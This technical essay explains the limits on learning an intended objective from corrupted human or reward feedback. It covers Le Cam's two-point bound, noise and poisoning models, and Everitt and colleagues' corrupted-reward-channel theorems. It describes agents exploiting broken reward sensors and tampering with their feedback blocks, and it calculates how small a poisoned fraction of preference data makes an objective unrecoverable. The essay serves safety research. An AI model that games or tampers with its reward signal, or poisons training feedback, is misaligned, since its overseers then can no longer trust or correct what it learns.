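# Limits on learning an objective when corrupted feedback looks like genuine preference

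## The learning problem and the two-worlds argument

Many machine-learning systems learn their objectives from people's judgments of their behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chat assistants, people compare pairs of answers. An algorithm uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores answers, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers with high scores. The procedure works to the extent that the comparisons reflect what the people wanted. Some comparisons do not, because people misread questions, get tired, believe false claims and judge matters they know little about.

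Statisticians and learning theorists have studied for decades how much error a learner can tolerate in the judgments it learns from. Much of what they found is encouraging, because careless mistakes scatter and enough data averages them out. Mistakes that form a pattern are harder to handle, especially when someone with different aims would have made the same judgments on purpose. Two explanations then fit the judgments equally well: the person made mistakes, or the person has different aims. A learner that receives only the judgments cannot tell which is correct.

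The *overseer* is the person, group or system whose judgments train the learner. The *intended objective* is the reward or loss that the learner should optimise but never observes directly. *Corrupted feedback* is any judgment that differs from what the intended objective would produce, whether through fatigue, ignorance or sabotage. The learner takes in a *record* of every prompt, pair of answers and judgment so far, and returns a *policy*, a rule that picks an answer for each prompt. The intended objective determines how good that policy is.

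### The running example

An overseer compares pairs of answers to a long list of prompts. On 90% of the prompts, nothing odd happens. On the other 10%, one answer is confident but wrong, the other is hedged but correct, and the overseer always picks the confident one.

In world A, the overseer values accuracy, but the confident tone misleads them and corrupts a tenth of their judgments. In world B, the overseer values confidence and means every judgment, so none of the feedback is corrupted. The two objectives agree on 90% of the prompts, for example because the more confident answer is also the more accurate one. The other 10%, where the better answer depends on the objective, are the *disputed prompts*.

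The two worlds produce the same record of judgments. "Reward confidence" is a *coherent alternative* to "reward accuracy" because it is a different objective under which the corrupted feedback would be correct. A and B are *indistinguishable worlds*, two combinations of objective and corruption that give the learner the same distribution of observations. An objective is *identifiable* when the distribution of the data determines it, so that a learner with unlimited data could find it. Here the distribution is the same whichever objective the overseer holds, so the objective is not identifiable.

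A policy's loss is the share of prompts on which it picks the worse answer by the intended objective. A policy that copies the overseer's choices has a loss of zero in world B and 10% in world A. A policy that picks the more accurate answer has a loss of 10% in world B and zero in world A. On a disputed prompt, any pick is wrong in exactly one of the two worlds, so the two losses add up to at least 10%, and at least one of them is 5% or more. A learner that knows both candidate objectives and chooses between them with a coin toss has an expected loss of 5% in each world, and no learner can get below 5% in both.

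This argument is complete when the two worlds produce identical records. In most real cases, the records may differ slightly, and how much that helps a learner tell the worlds apart depends on how one measures the difference.

### Total variation and KL divergence

One bent coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 40%. Somebody picks one of them and reports the tosses.

*Total variation distance* (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. For a single toss, the coins' probabilities of heads differ by 0.6 − 0.4, so TV is 0.2. If both coins are equally likely beforehand, the best guess about which one was tossed is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. Here that is 40%, not much better than the 50% error rate of guessing without seeing the toss.

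The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average evidence per observation for one distribution against another, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. A head multiplies the odds on the first coin by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which adds 0.405 to the natural log of the odds, and a tail subtracts the same amount. If the first coin is the one being tossed, the average gain per toss is 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405, or about 0.081. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) applies the two-worlds argument to preference feedback and gives the general formula. For coins with heads probabilities ½ + ε and ½ − ε, the KL divergence is 4ε·atanh(2ε), where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For small ε this is close to 8ε², so halving the bias leaves about a quarter of the evidence per toss.

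KL divergence is popular because it adds across independent observations, so the KL of a hundred independent tosses is a hundred times the KL of one. TV has no such simple rule. When the learner chooses its questions based on earlier answers, the KL over the whole record is still a sum, over questions, of the expected KL of each answer given everything that came before. Gaikwad uses this fact to cover learners that pick their own queries. In the running example, if the overseer's reply to every available comparison has the same distribution in both worlds, every term in the sum is zero, so no choice of questions within that format can help the learner tell the worlds apart.

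### The two-point bound

The general result is Le Cam's two-point method, after the statistician Lucien Le Cam, and it appears in most courses on statistical theory. The version in Han (2021), in *Le Cam's two-point method*, needs one condition, called separation: whatever policy the learner returns, its losses in the two worlds add up to at least some Δ > 0. In the running example Δ is 0.10. The conclusion is that every learner has an expected loss of at least

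(Δ/2)(1 − TV)

in one of the two worlds, where TV is the distance between the two distributions of the *whole record*, not of one judgment.

For the proof, let p_A(r) and p_B(r) be the probabilities of record r in the two worlds. After seeing r, the learner returns a policy whose losses in those worlds are L_A(r) and L_B(r). Losses are never negative.

1. The worse of two expected losses is at least their average, which is ½ times the sum over all records of p_A(r)·L_A(r) + p_B(r)·L_B(r).
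2. Let m(r) be the smaller of p_A(r) and p_B(r). Putting m(r) in place of both probabilities can only lower the sum, so the average is at least ½ times the sum of m(r)·[L_A(r) + L_B(r)].
3. By separation the bracket is at least Δ for every record. The average is therefore at least Δ/2 times the sum of m(r).
4. The sum of m(r) is the overlap of the two distributions, and the overlap equals 1 − TV.

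In step 2, the learner returns the same policy for a given record whichever world produced it, so L_A(r) and L_B(r) belong to one policy and separation applies to them. This also holds for a randomized learner, since its random choices can be counted as part of the record. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) explains step 4. The event with the largest difference in probability between the two worlds consists of all the records that are more likely in A than in B. TV is the amount by which p_A exceeds p_B on that event, and the rest of p_A is the overlap.

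Bates and Morgan (2024), in *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics*, reach the bound another way, by turning any learner into a test between the worlds. The test picks the world in which the learner's policy does better. If that choice is wrong, the policy must have lost at least Δ/2 in the true world. No test errs less often than (1 − TV)/2 on average, so a learner with very small losses would give a test that errs less often than is possible. This argument is perhaps easier to remember than the four steps, but its constant is half as large because it leaves out any loss the policy incurs when the test is correct.

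TV over a long record is usually hard to compute, so people replace it with KL. The tool is an inequality of Bretagnolle and Huber from 1978, which in its handiest form reads TV ≤ 1 − ½·exp(−KL). Putting it into the bound gives an expected loss, in the worse world, of at least

(Δ/4)·exp(−KL),

again with KL taken over the whole record. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023) lists the same two ingredients among its lemmas. The swap costs something. With identical worlds KL is zero and the formula gives Δ/4, when the true answer is Δ/2. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the factor ½ in the inequality to about 0.69, which recovers part of the loss. For short records there is also Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), which is almost exact for a single toss of the bent coins but gives no information once KL reaches 2.

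The coin example shows how loose the exponential form can be. *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* gives a version for tests, in which the larger of the two error probabilities after n independent observations is at least ¼·exp(−n·KL), where KL is now measured per observation.

| Tosses | KL over the record | TV over the record | Error of the best guess | Bound ¼·exp(−KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
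| 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 27% | 11% |
| 100 | 8.1 | 0.96 | 2.2% | 0.0075% |

At a hundred tosses, the bound holds but is nearly useless as an estimate of the error. Its purpose is to rule out learning that is too fast.

### Identical, close, and made identical

Discussions of corrupted feedback often run together three situations that call for quite different remedies.

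In the running example as it stands, the two worlds produce identical distributions of judgments. TV and KL are therefore zero whether there is one judgment or ten billion, and the bound stays at 5%. Hiring more overseers of the same kind, using a larger model, or fitting the comparisons better does not help. If anything, a better fit makes matters worse in world A, because the model reproduces the overseer's mistakes more faithfully.

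Suppose instead that an overseer who values accuracy sometimes checks the facts and picks the hedged correct answer on 60% of the disputed prompts, while an overseer who values confidence picks it on 40%. The two distributions are now close but different, and each disputed judgment is a toss of one of the bent coins. Only one prompt in ten is disputed, so the average evidence per judgment is about 0.0081. The bound on the worse loss is then 0.025·exp(−0.0081n), which is 1.1% after a hundred judgments and practically zero after a thousand. Learning does succeed here, because a thousand judgments contain about a hundred disputed ones, and a learner that knows which they are can take a majority vote among them and pick the wrong world only about 2% of the time. The objective is therefore identifiable with enough data.

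The same method gives the usual rates of learning when the two worlds move closer together as the data grow. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) applies it to human annotators, in a model where one number sets how far an annotator's labels depart from coin tosses. The proof compares an annotator whose number is zero with one whose number is proportional to 1/√n. No method can reliably tell the two apart from n labels, so the error in estimating the number does shrink as labels accumulate, but no faster than 1/√n.

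In the remaining situation, an adversary makes different distributions identical. In the earlier example, honest overseers pick the hedged answer 60% of the time in world A and 40% in world B. Suppose a saboteur writes one sixth of the judgments on disputed prompts. In world A the saboteur always votes for the confident answer, so the hedged answer's share is five sixths of 60%, or 50%. In world B the saboteur always votes for the hedged answer, so its share is five sixths of 40%, plus one sixth, which is also 50%. Both records look like tosses of a fair coin, so collecting a million judgments instead of ten doesn't help identify the objective.

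Han proves that this trick is general. Whenever two distributions are close enough in TV, relative to the *corrupted fraction* η (the share of feedback that may be corrupted), the adversary can make the two mixtures exactly equal by adding to each world what the other has more of. Han applies this to estimating the mean of a bell curve from n samples when a fraction η of them may come from anywhere. The squared error is at least of order 1/n + η². The 1/n term is ordinary sampling error and vanishes with more data, but the η² term is an *error floor* that remains however much data arrives.

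Learning theorists call this construction the method of induced distributions. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a small example, adapted from a theorem of Kearns and Li, that closely matches the disputed prompts. Two candidate rules agree on a common input and disagree on a rare one. Whenever the adversary gets a chance to tamper, it submits the rare input with the wrong label. If these chances come exactly as often as honest examples of the rare input, the learner receives that input with both labels equally often, whichever rule is true. If the rare input makes up 10% of cases, the adversary needs to control slightly less than 10% of the data.

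No amount of data helps in either the saboteur's case or the original running example. Removing the saboteur would solve the first problem, because the remaining honest judgments differ between the two worlds. That remedy isn't available in the original example, where the overseer's own sincere judgments are the same in both worlds.

### Kinds of corruption

Whether a given pair of worlds is possible depends on what corruption one allows, and theorists have studied several kinds.

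The mildest corruption is random flips, which reverse each judgment with a fixed probability below one half, regardless of content. Diochnos shows why these are harmless in the long run. If a rule has true error R and a fraction η of the labels flip, the rule disagrees with the noisy labels at rate η + R(1 − 2η). This rate rises with R, so the rule that best fits the noisy labels is still the best rule. Noise multiplies the gaps between rules' error rates by 1 − 2η, and the sample size that suffices in Angluin and Laird's classic result grows with the inverse square of that factor. A 40% flip rate therefore multiplies that sample size by 25. A variant called Massart noise lets the flip rate vary between inputs but keeps it below one half on each. The rate would vary this way for human experts who find some cases harder than others.

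In the next case, an arbitrary fraction of the judgments is corrupted. Chance still decides which judgments an adversary can tamper with, but the adversary chooses what to write there and can take into account everything that came before. Diochnos finds that an adversary who can change only labels is statistically no harder to withstand than random flips, provided that some rule available to the learner fits the clean data perfectly. If the adversary can also change inputs, it can concentrate its share of the data on the rare disputed case, and then the construction of Kearns and Li applies.

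A budget over rounds suits learning through continued interaction. The adversary has a total corruption budget C over T rounds and chooses where to use it. Diochnos similarly distinguishes noise, in which tampering opportunities arise by chance, from poisoning, in which the adversary has a budget in advance and picks its targets. A small budget used on well-chosen judgments can do far more damage than the same amount of random error.

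Corruption can also follow a systematic rule, where the content of the prompt or the answers determines which judgments are wrong. Gaikwad, for instance, studies feedback with a consistent bias on a fixed subset of contexts. The running example also fits this category, with the rule "prefer the confident answer", and requires no adversary. Its overall error rate is only 10%, but it falls outside Massart noise because the flip rate on disputed prompts in world A is 100%. A learner can recover from 40% random flips but not from this 10%, so the overall error rate is a poor guide to the harm done.

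Random flips also let a learner estimate how corrupted its data are, provided that one of the available rules is exactly right. The rate at which the best-fitting rule disagrees with the data is then an estimate of the noise rate. This method fails for systematic errors. In world A, "prefer the confident answer" fits every judgment, so the estimated corruption is zero even though the feedback is corrupted.

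Finally, if we assume nothing about the corruption, any feedback record is compatible with any objective, because some pattern of errors can explain whatever the objective does not. We are in this position when we don't know the rule that turns an overseer's values into judgments.

### What the bound claims

A lower bound of this sort concerns the worst case over a class of worlds. Lafferty, Liu and Wasserman (2010), in *Minimax Theory*, describe the field as a search for the best possible performance under given assumptions, and the bound depends heavily on those assumptions. In the running example, the assumption is that A and B are both possible. The bound then implies that no learner does well in both, but a particular learner may still do well in the world we are in. For example, a learner that copies the overseer is perfect if that world is B.

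The bound also doesn't measure how likely world A is. The proof averages the losses in the two worlds, so the bound also applies to a learner that starts by considering them equally probable. A learner with good reason to assign world A a probability of 95% can aim for accuracy and expect to lose only 0.5% (5% of 10%). The record is equally probable in both worlds, so the 95% must come from another source, perhaps knowledge of how people judge confident prose or a separate check of the facts.

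Two possible worlds are enough to prove an impossibility because adding more worlds to the class can never lower the worst case. Removing worlds can lower it, even to zero. The bound therefore no longer applies if someone can rule out B on other grounds or obtain a kind of feedback that differs between A and B. As Han remarks, the hard part of applying the method is finding the right pair. Both worlds also need to be plausible, since an impossibility proved with an absurd second world is valid but gives little reason to worry.

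Scarlett, in *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, cautions that the models simple enough for this kind of analysis may be too simple. Unlike the bent coins that represent them, real overseers learn, confer and change their minds, and some of what they do outside the comparisons may bear on what they value. The caution applies less when the two worlds produce identical records. The rates for close worlds depend on the details of the model, but the 5% in the running example requires only that the two objectives disagree on a tenth of the prompts and that the records do not differ.

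## Rewards that may be corrupted in any state

The overseer in the running example judges a fixed list of prompts. A reinforcement learning agent instead collects numerical rewards as it moves through an environment, so its behaviour affects which feedback it gets, and training can draw it towards places where the feedback is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalised this problem, and later work still builds on that treatment. In one of the paper's examples, a boat-racing agent scored well by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, an imagined house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, so that the sensor reads the maximum.

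Their model extends the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an agent that acts over time. It has finitely many states, finitely many actions, and probabilities for which state follows each action. Every state s has a *true reward* R(s) between 0 and 1, which expresses the intended objective and which the agent never observes. The agent receives the *observed reward*, which a *corruption function* C computes from the state and the true reward:

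observed reward in s = C_s(R(s)).

C_s leaves the reward unchanged in an uncorrupted state, but turns every true reward into 1 in the shower. Averaging doesn't correct this error, because the robot observes a reward of 1 every time it returns to the shower. The model's other assumptions make the agent's task easier, since the corruption function stays fixed over time and the agent always knows which state it is in.

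The agent knows only that its world belongs to some class of worlds. A policy is now any rule that picks the next action from everything observed so far, so the term covers every possible learning algorithm. A policy's *regret* in a given world after t steps is how much more true reward the best policy for that world would have collected in expectation. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret in any world of the class.

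### The mirror-world proof

Theorem 11 of the paper concerns a class that contains every true reward function and every corruption function, with rewards on an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1. In such a class, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with its mirror image.

1. Take any world, with true reward R and corruption C. In its mirror world the true reward is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function first undoes the reversal and then does what C did: it sends x to C_s(1 − x). The mirror world is in the class because the class contains all such functions.
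2. The observed reward in the mirror world is C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))), which equals C_s(R(s)). The two worlds therefore produce the same observations, and any policy behaves identically in both.
3. A visit to state s is worth R(s) in one world and 1 − R(s) in the other, which adds up to 1. Over t steps, a policy that collects G in the original world collects t − G in the mirror.
4. Let M and m be the largest and smallest totals that any policy can collect in the original world. By step 3, the largest total in the mirror world is t − m.
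5. The policy's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror. These add up to M − m, whatever G is, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.
6. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Starting from the world where this gap is widest gives the theorem.

This is the two-point bound with a TV of zero and a separation of M − m. Suppose the house robot observes a reward of 1 for both showering and baking cakes. In the first world, showering is worth 0 and baking is worth 1. In the second, the values are swapped. A robot that spends 70 of its 100 steps baking and the rest showering has a regret of 30 in the first world and 70 in the second.

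Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, retells the proof as a game with two buttons, exactly one of which pays a point. After four rounds, the scorekeeper's reports reverse. Perhaps the payouts swapped and the scorekeeper is honest, or perhaps the payouts stayed the same and the scorekeeper now reports the opposite of every result. Both explanations produce the same record of reports however long the game continues, but one independently verified result would settle the question.

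The factor of one half comes from using only two worlds, and it understates the difficulty when there are many states. Suppose the agent can move freely among n states and observes the same reward in all of them. In expectation, at least one state receives no more than 1/n of the agent's visits. The class contains a world where that state is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, and in that world the agent's regret is at least 1 − 1/n per step. An agent that picks states uniformly at random never does worse than this. The result agrees with Everitt and colleagues, who conclude more bluntly that no agent can outperform a random one without some assumption about the corruption.

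### Whether the theorem is trivial

An obvious complaint about the theorem is that it allows every corruption, so of course the objective can't be learned. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives about the simplest example, a corruption function that replaces all feedback with a constant.

Everitt and colleagues call the result "not surprising", since a class with all corruption functions leaves effectively no connection between observed and true reward. They think it should encourage us to state precisely how the two are related. This seems right. Theorem 11 means that anyone who expects an agent to learn from its rewards is relying on some restriction on the corruption and ought to be able to name it, but it gives no reason to think that any actual reward signal is hopeless.

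The complaint is stronger against the particular worlds in the proof. If the original world has no corrupted rewards, the observed rewards in its mirror are wrong in every state except those with a true reward of exactly one half. A designer who knows that most sensors work most of the time can rule out the mirror world. However, the paper's next negative result shows that a modest cap on the number of corrupt states does not always make the objective learnable.

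### Two corrupt states are enough

Everitt and colleagues divide the states into safe ones, which are never corrupt, and risky ones, of which at most q are corrupt. They considered assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true reward, but rejected this because all of their examples violate it. In the shower example, the observed reward is 1 when the true reward may be 0.

The environment is also easy for the agent, which can reach every state and stay in any of them for as long as it likes. High rewards are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them are worth ½ or more. These assumptions favour the agent, so a failure under them is more telling.

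Theorem 16 covers an agent that maximises the reward it observes and a Bayesian agent that models the corruption. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability for every world in the class, updates on what it observes, and maximises expected *true* reward, using the observed reward only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues prove that whenever the cap allows two or more corrupt states, some class of worlds meets all the assumptions but leaves both agents with a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states.

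In the construction with ten risky states, the observed rewards of those states are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and any safe states are worth only 0.1. The agent can jump to any risky state in one step. After visiting them all, the agent that maximises observed reward settles in the state that shows 1.0. One world consistent with these observed rewards has two corrupt states, where the state that shows 1.0 is worth 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 is worth 1.0. The true rewards are still the same ten numbers, so high rewards are as common as the assumptions require. In this world the agent receives a true reward of 0.1 per step when it could receive 1, so its regret is 0.9 per step for as long as it runs.

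The Bayesian agent may prefer a different state, such as the one that shows 0.8 if its prior makes very high readings suspicious. But in another world with the same readings, that state is worth 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 is worth 1. If the agent distrusts the readings so much that it prefers the state that shows 0.1, it does badly in the world where the readings are accurate, because that state is worth only 0.1 there. For any preference the agent can end up with, some world in the class makes that preference nearly as bad as possible, and nothing the agent observes distinguishes that world from the one it expects.

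The proof for the Bayesian agent requires a prior under which, in at least one world of the class, a single state has a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others once the agent has visited every state. Everitt and colleagues note that some highly uniform priors fail this condition because they produce a tie for the best state in every world, but that the priors that satisfy it have measure 1 among all possible priors (leaving aside trivial classes), so the exceptions are negligible.

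The regret of 0.9 is a worst case, and a Bayesian agent might expect to do much better. If, after seeing the ten readings, it believes that exactly two states are corrupt and that every pair is equally likely, it gives the state that shows 1.0 an 80% chance of being honest and expects to lose less than 0.2 per step by going there. How reassuring this is depends on which states tend to be corrupt. In the boat race and the shower, the agent prefers the corrupt states, which Everitt and colleagues observe would be highly unlikely if corruption were random. An agent that searches for high readings will find the broken sensor that produces one. In a small simulated grid, they placed four tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that showed 1 but was worth nothing. An agent trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, collected an average observed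 reward of 0.92 and an average true reward of about 0.01.

Quantilisation is a partial remedy that needs no extra data. The agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward reaches a threshold. Under the same assumptions, this limits regret to 0.69 per step when two states in ten are corrupt, and to about 0.06 when one in a thousand is.

### Learning about a state from elsewhere

Both agents in Theorem 16 fail because they can learn a state's reward only from that state itself. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. If the sensor in the shower is broken, every reading about the shower comes from that sensor, and the agents have no readings from elsewhere to check it against.

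They therefore consider *decoupled feedback*. In each state, the agent now receives a reading about a randomly chosen state, which may not be the one it is in. The reading is blank if the chosen state's reward can't be observed from the agent's current state. For example, the house robot might stand in the kitchen and ask a person whether showering is worthwhile. Corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the reading. An honest state gives correct readings about every state whose reward can be observed from it, while a corrupt state may give false readings about any of them.

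The smallest example has two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and an agent that knows at most one state is corrupt. Under ordinary feedback, the agent reads a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, as observed, or both 0 if state 2 is corrupt, or both 1 if state 1 is corrupt. The agent can rule out only 1 and 0, which would require both states to be corrupt. Under decoupled feedback, if the agent reads 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2 from each of the two states, those must be the true rewards, because at least one of the states is not corrupt.

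| Feedback | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 for state 1 | 1 for state 2 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | 0 for state 1, 1 for state 2 | 0 for state 1, 1 for state 2 | (0, 1) |

Any alternative to (0, 1) now implies that both states gave false readings, which the cap rules out. The cap is the same in both rows, so the improvement comes entirely from the extra readings.

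Two places were enough here because their readings matched. Had they differed, the agent would have known that one state was corrupt but not which. Theorem 19 gives a condition that works whatever the readings turn out to be. The agent can learn the true reward of every state in finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of the following holds:

- the agent can observe its reward from a safe state;
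- the agent can observe its reward from more than 2q states, when at most q states are corrupt.

A reading taken in a safe state is correct by definition. The 2q condition guarantees that most readings are correct. With 2q + 1 states to observe from, at most q readings are false, so at least q + 1 are correct and agree with each other. With exactly 2q states, q corrupt states could all give the same false value and tie the vote, and the readings would be the same whichever half was corrupt. Everitt and colleagues add that slightly weaker conditions would be enough if the agent identified corrupt states as it went along and stopped counting them.

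The average regret of the Bayesian agent from Theorem 16 also falls to zero over time under these conditions. The agent reasons as before, but its readings can now contradict one another. The guarantee covers what an agent can eventually learn, but not how quickly. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has collected every reading, and the bound on the expected time this takes grows exponentially with the distance between states. For a hundred states, four actions, and at most ten expected steps between any two states, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps. The vote also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, and the paper leaves open what happens when that information may be corrupt too.

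Everitt and colleagues use the condition to compare sources of feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning satisfies it only if there is no corruption. Stories about how people live can describe almost any state and reach the agent almost anywhere, so a majority vote is plausible. A person can carefully evaluate situations while the agent is back in the laboratory, which may serve as a safe state. Watching a person act is a borderline case, because actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

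They give an example of how this last source can fail. Whenever the agent is in state 2, it observes the person trying to stay there, and half of these attempts succeed. The person may really want to stay, or may want to leave while the agent's sensors misreport the action in state 2. In the second case, half of the attempts to leave succeed. The agent can't tell these two worlds apart, and state 1 provides no evidence about which is real. If the agent considers corruption the less likely explanation, it stays in state 2 forever, which gives it the maximum regret if the person wants to leave.

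Uesato and colleagues used decoupling to train agents. At each step, their agent takes one action and asks for approval of another, drawn independently from the same policy. They assume that corruption adds a fixed amount to the feedback in each state, whichever action the agent asked about. The corruption then raises the approval of all actions equally, so on average it doesn't change which actions training favours. In a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and could push around the blocks that stored their feedback, an ordinary agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and earned an average return of 1.0. The best decoupled agent tampered in 6% and earned 13.7. A matching agent that received approval only for the action it took tampered in 18% and earned 13.4, so most of the gain came from the switch to approval and a smaller part from decoupling. Uesato and colleagues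 consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. It fails, for example, if taking an action can inflate the approval of that action specifically.

A state's reward reading can also be checked against those of its neighbours. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that true reward changes only gradually from one state to the next, and that corrupt readings stick out. Its algorithm marks the states whose readings differ too sharply from the others and replaces those readings with cautious estimates based on the rest. In a small grid where corrupt corners showed a reward of 11 instead of 6, an agent trained on the raw readings earned a true return of 48. With the correction it earned 64, as much as an agent trained on the true rewards, but it needed about 1.8 times as many episodes. The designer must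 specify in advance how fast the true reward may change.

### When the overseer is the source of the error

The majority vote relies on the assumption that whether a reading is corrupt depends on where the agent receives it. Everitt and colleagues find this assumption natural for faulty sensors, since a short circuit in the shower doesn't affect what the robot hears in the kitchen. But they write that cases where a person systematically acts against their own interests in certain situations, or evaluates some situations wrongly, are "likely better analysed under different assumptions".

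Suppose that in world A of the running example, where a confident tone misleads the overseer, an agent can ask about a disputed prompt from a hundred different states. It receives the same mistaken judgment each time, so the vote is unanimous but wrong. In the model, every state from which the agent can hear such a judgment is corrupt, so q is at least a hundred and the condition requires more than two hundred states. If the added states all lead to the same overseer, they raise q by the same number. The method of Mancuso and colleagues does no better, because a general preference for confident answers affects similar prompts equally and leaves no spikes to detect. Uesato and colleagues assume that approval is accurate, and in their experiments it came from a network trained on the true rewards.

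Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their no-free-lunch theorem carries over to decoupled feedback because, without a further assumption, the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way. Worlds A and B are such a pair. In world A, the overseer makes a mistake in turning values into judgments, and makes it whatever state the agent is in when it asks.

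## How large a corrupted fraction makes the objective unrecoverable

How much corruption a learner can withstand depends on how the corrupted judgments enter the record. In the running example, the fraction needed to hide the objective ranges from 5% to 50%. In world A, errors in 10% of the judgments hide the intended objective completely, yet a learner can recover it when 40% of the judgments are flipped at random.

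### Random flips and the one-half barrier

Flipping judgments at random at a rate η multiplies the gaps between rules' error rates by 1 − 2η, so the gaps vanish when η is one half. Each judgment is then equally likely to favor either answer, regardless of which one the overseer prefers, and the record contains no information about the objective.

Learning gets steadily more expensive as the rate approaches one half. Diochnos derives a sufficient sample size for a learner that picks the best-fitting of N candidate rules and must, with probability 1 − δ, have a true error below τ:

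2·ln(2N/δ) / (τ²(1 − 2η)²).

With a thousand candidate objectives, a target error of 5% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 8,500 judgments when none are flipped. It rises to about 212,000 at a flip rate of 40%, 21 million at 49%, and 2.1 billion at 49.9%.

To use the formula, a learner needs only an upper bound on the flip rate η, and it can find one from the data if one of the candidates is exactly right. A procedure by Angluin and Laird tries 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on as the bound, halving the distance to one half and drawing a larger sample each time. It stops when some candidate's disagreement with the sample falls clearly below the current bound. With high probability, it takes at most four rounds for a flip rate of 40% and at most seven for 49%, but the number of rounds grows without limit as the rate approaches one half.

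All of this assumes that the flip rate is below one half, but the learner cannot check this from the record. If the flip rate is 70%, then 70% of judgments match the opposite of the overseer's real preference, so an overseer who held the opposite objective and erred on 30% of judgments would produce the same record. In general, an objective with flip rate η is indistinguishable from the opposite objective with flip rate 1 − η. The two objectives disagree on every prompt, so by the two-point bound no learner can have an expected loss below 50% in both worlds.

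A learner can still recover the objective when most judgments are flipped, provided it knows that most are flipped. If 70% of the judgments are wrong, it can reverse them all, which leaves 30% wrong. It only needs to know whether the flip rate is above or below one half. That is usually a mild assumption, because the opposite objective would imply an implausible overseer who wants the worse answer to every prompt. The assumption can still fail through a simple fault, such as a labelling interface that swaps its two buttons, which makes the record look like flawless feedback from that overseer.

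The barrier also stays at one half for an adversary who can change only the labels of randomly chosen judgments, provided, as before, that one candidate rule is exactly right. The proof, which goes back to Sloan, starts with a record in which the adversary has flipped every judgment within reach, and then lets the adversary restore some of them. Each restored judgment removes one disagreement from the true rule's count and at most one from any other rule's, so the true rule's lead never shrinks.

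In the running example, an adversary who can corrupt a random 5% of judgments can corrupt only about 5% of the disputed ones, and the other 95% still show what the overseer prefers. The tolerable fraction falls sharply if the adversary can choose which judgments to corrupt.

### Inserting feedback

Suppose now that the adversary can write whole entries. Each entry in the record is honest with probability 1 − η, and otherwise the adversary supplies any prompt, any pair of answers and any judgment. Let P and Q be the distributions of honest entries under two objectives. The adversary can make the two worlds indistinguishable exactly when

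TV(P, Q) ≤ η/(1 − η).

The condition follows from counting probabilities.

1. Let N be the distribution of the adversary's entries in the first world and N′ their distribution in the second. The two records have the same distribution when (1 − η)P + ηN = (1 − η)Q + ηN′, which rearranges to (1 − η)(P − Q) = η(N′ − N).
2. For any event, the right-hand side is at most η, because two probabilities differ by at most 1. For some event the left-hand side equals (1 − η)·TV(P, Q). So the records can match only if (1 − η)·TV(P, Q) ≤ η, which is the condition.
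3. For the converse, note that a shared record must contain each entry at least as often as either kind of honest overseer produces it. That is 1 − η times the larger of the entry's two probabilities.
4. The larger probabilities, summed over all entries, come to 1 + TV(P, Q), since the smaller ones sum to 1 − TV(P, Q) and all of them together to 2. The required entries therefore fit into the record if (1 − η)(1 + TV(P, Q)) ≤ 1, which is the same condition again. If there is room left over, the adversary fills it with the same entries in both worlds.

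At η = 1/2 the right-hand side of the condition is 1, and TV never exceeds 1, so the adversary can make any two objectives indistinguishable. It does this by imitating, in each world, an honest overseer from the other. In both worlds, half the entries then fit each objective, and nothing in the record shows which half is genuine.

In the running example, both overseers judge the same prompts, always give the same answer to a given prompt, and differ on 10% of them. The TV between their honest feedback is therefore 0.10, and the saboteur needs η = 0.10/1.10, or about 9.1%. In a record of 1,100 entries, 1,000 are honest, and 100 of those are disputed. The saboteur adds the other 100, which are disputed entries with the opposite judgment. In both worlds the learner receives 900 undisputed entries, 100 disputed judgments for the confident answer and 100 for the hedged one.

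A learner that knows disputed prompts should make up 10% of the record could notice that something is wrong, since they now make up 18%, but it still couldn't tell which hundred entries the saboteur wrote.

An adversary who can choose which honest judgments to flip needs to corrupt even less of the record. Flipping half of the disputed judgments changes 5% of the record and produces the same even split in both worlds, without altering how often any prompt appears. More generally, an adversary who replaces a fraction η of the record can make two objectives indistinguishable when TV(P, Q) ≤ 2η, because it only has to move each distribution halfway towards the other. At η = 1/2, every pair of objectives also meets this condition.

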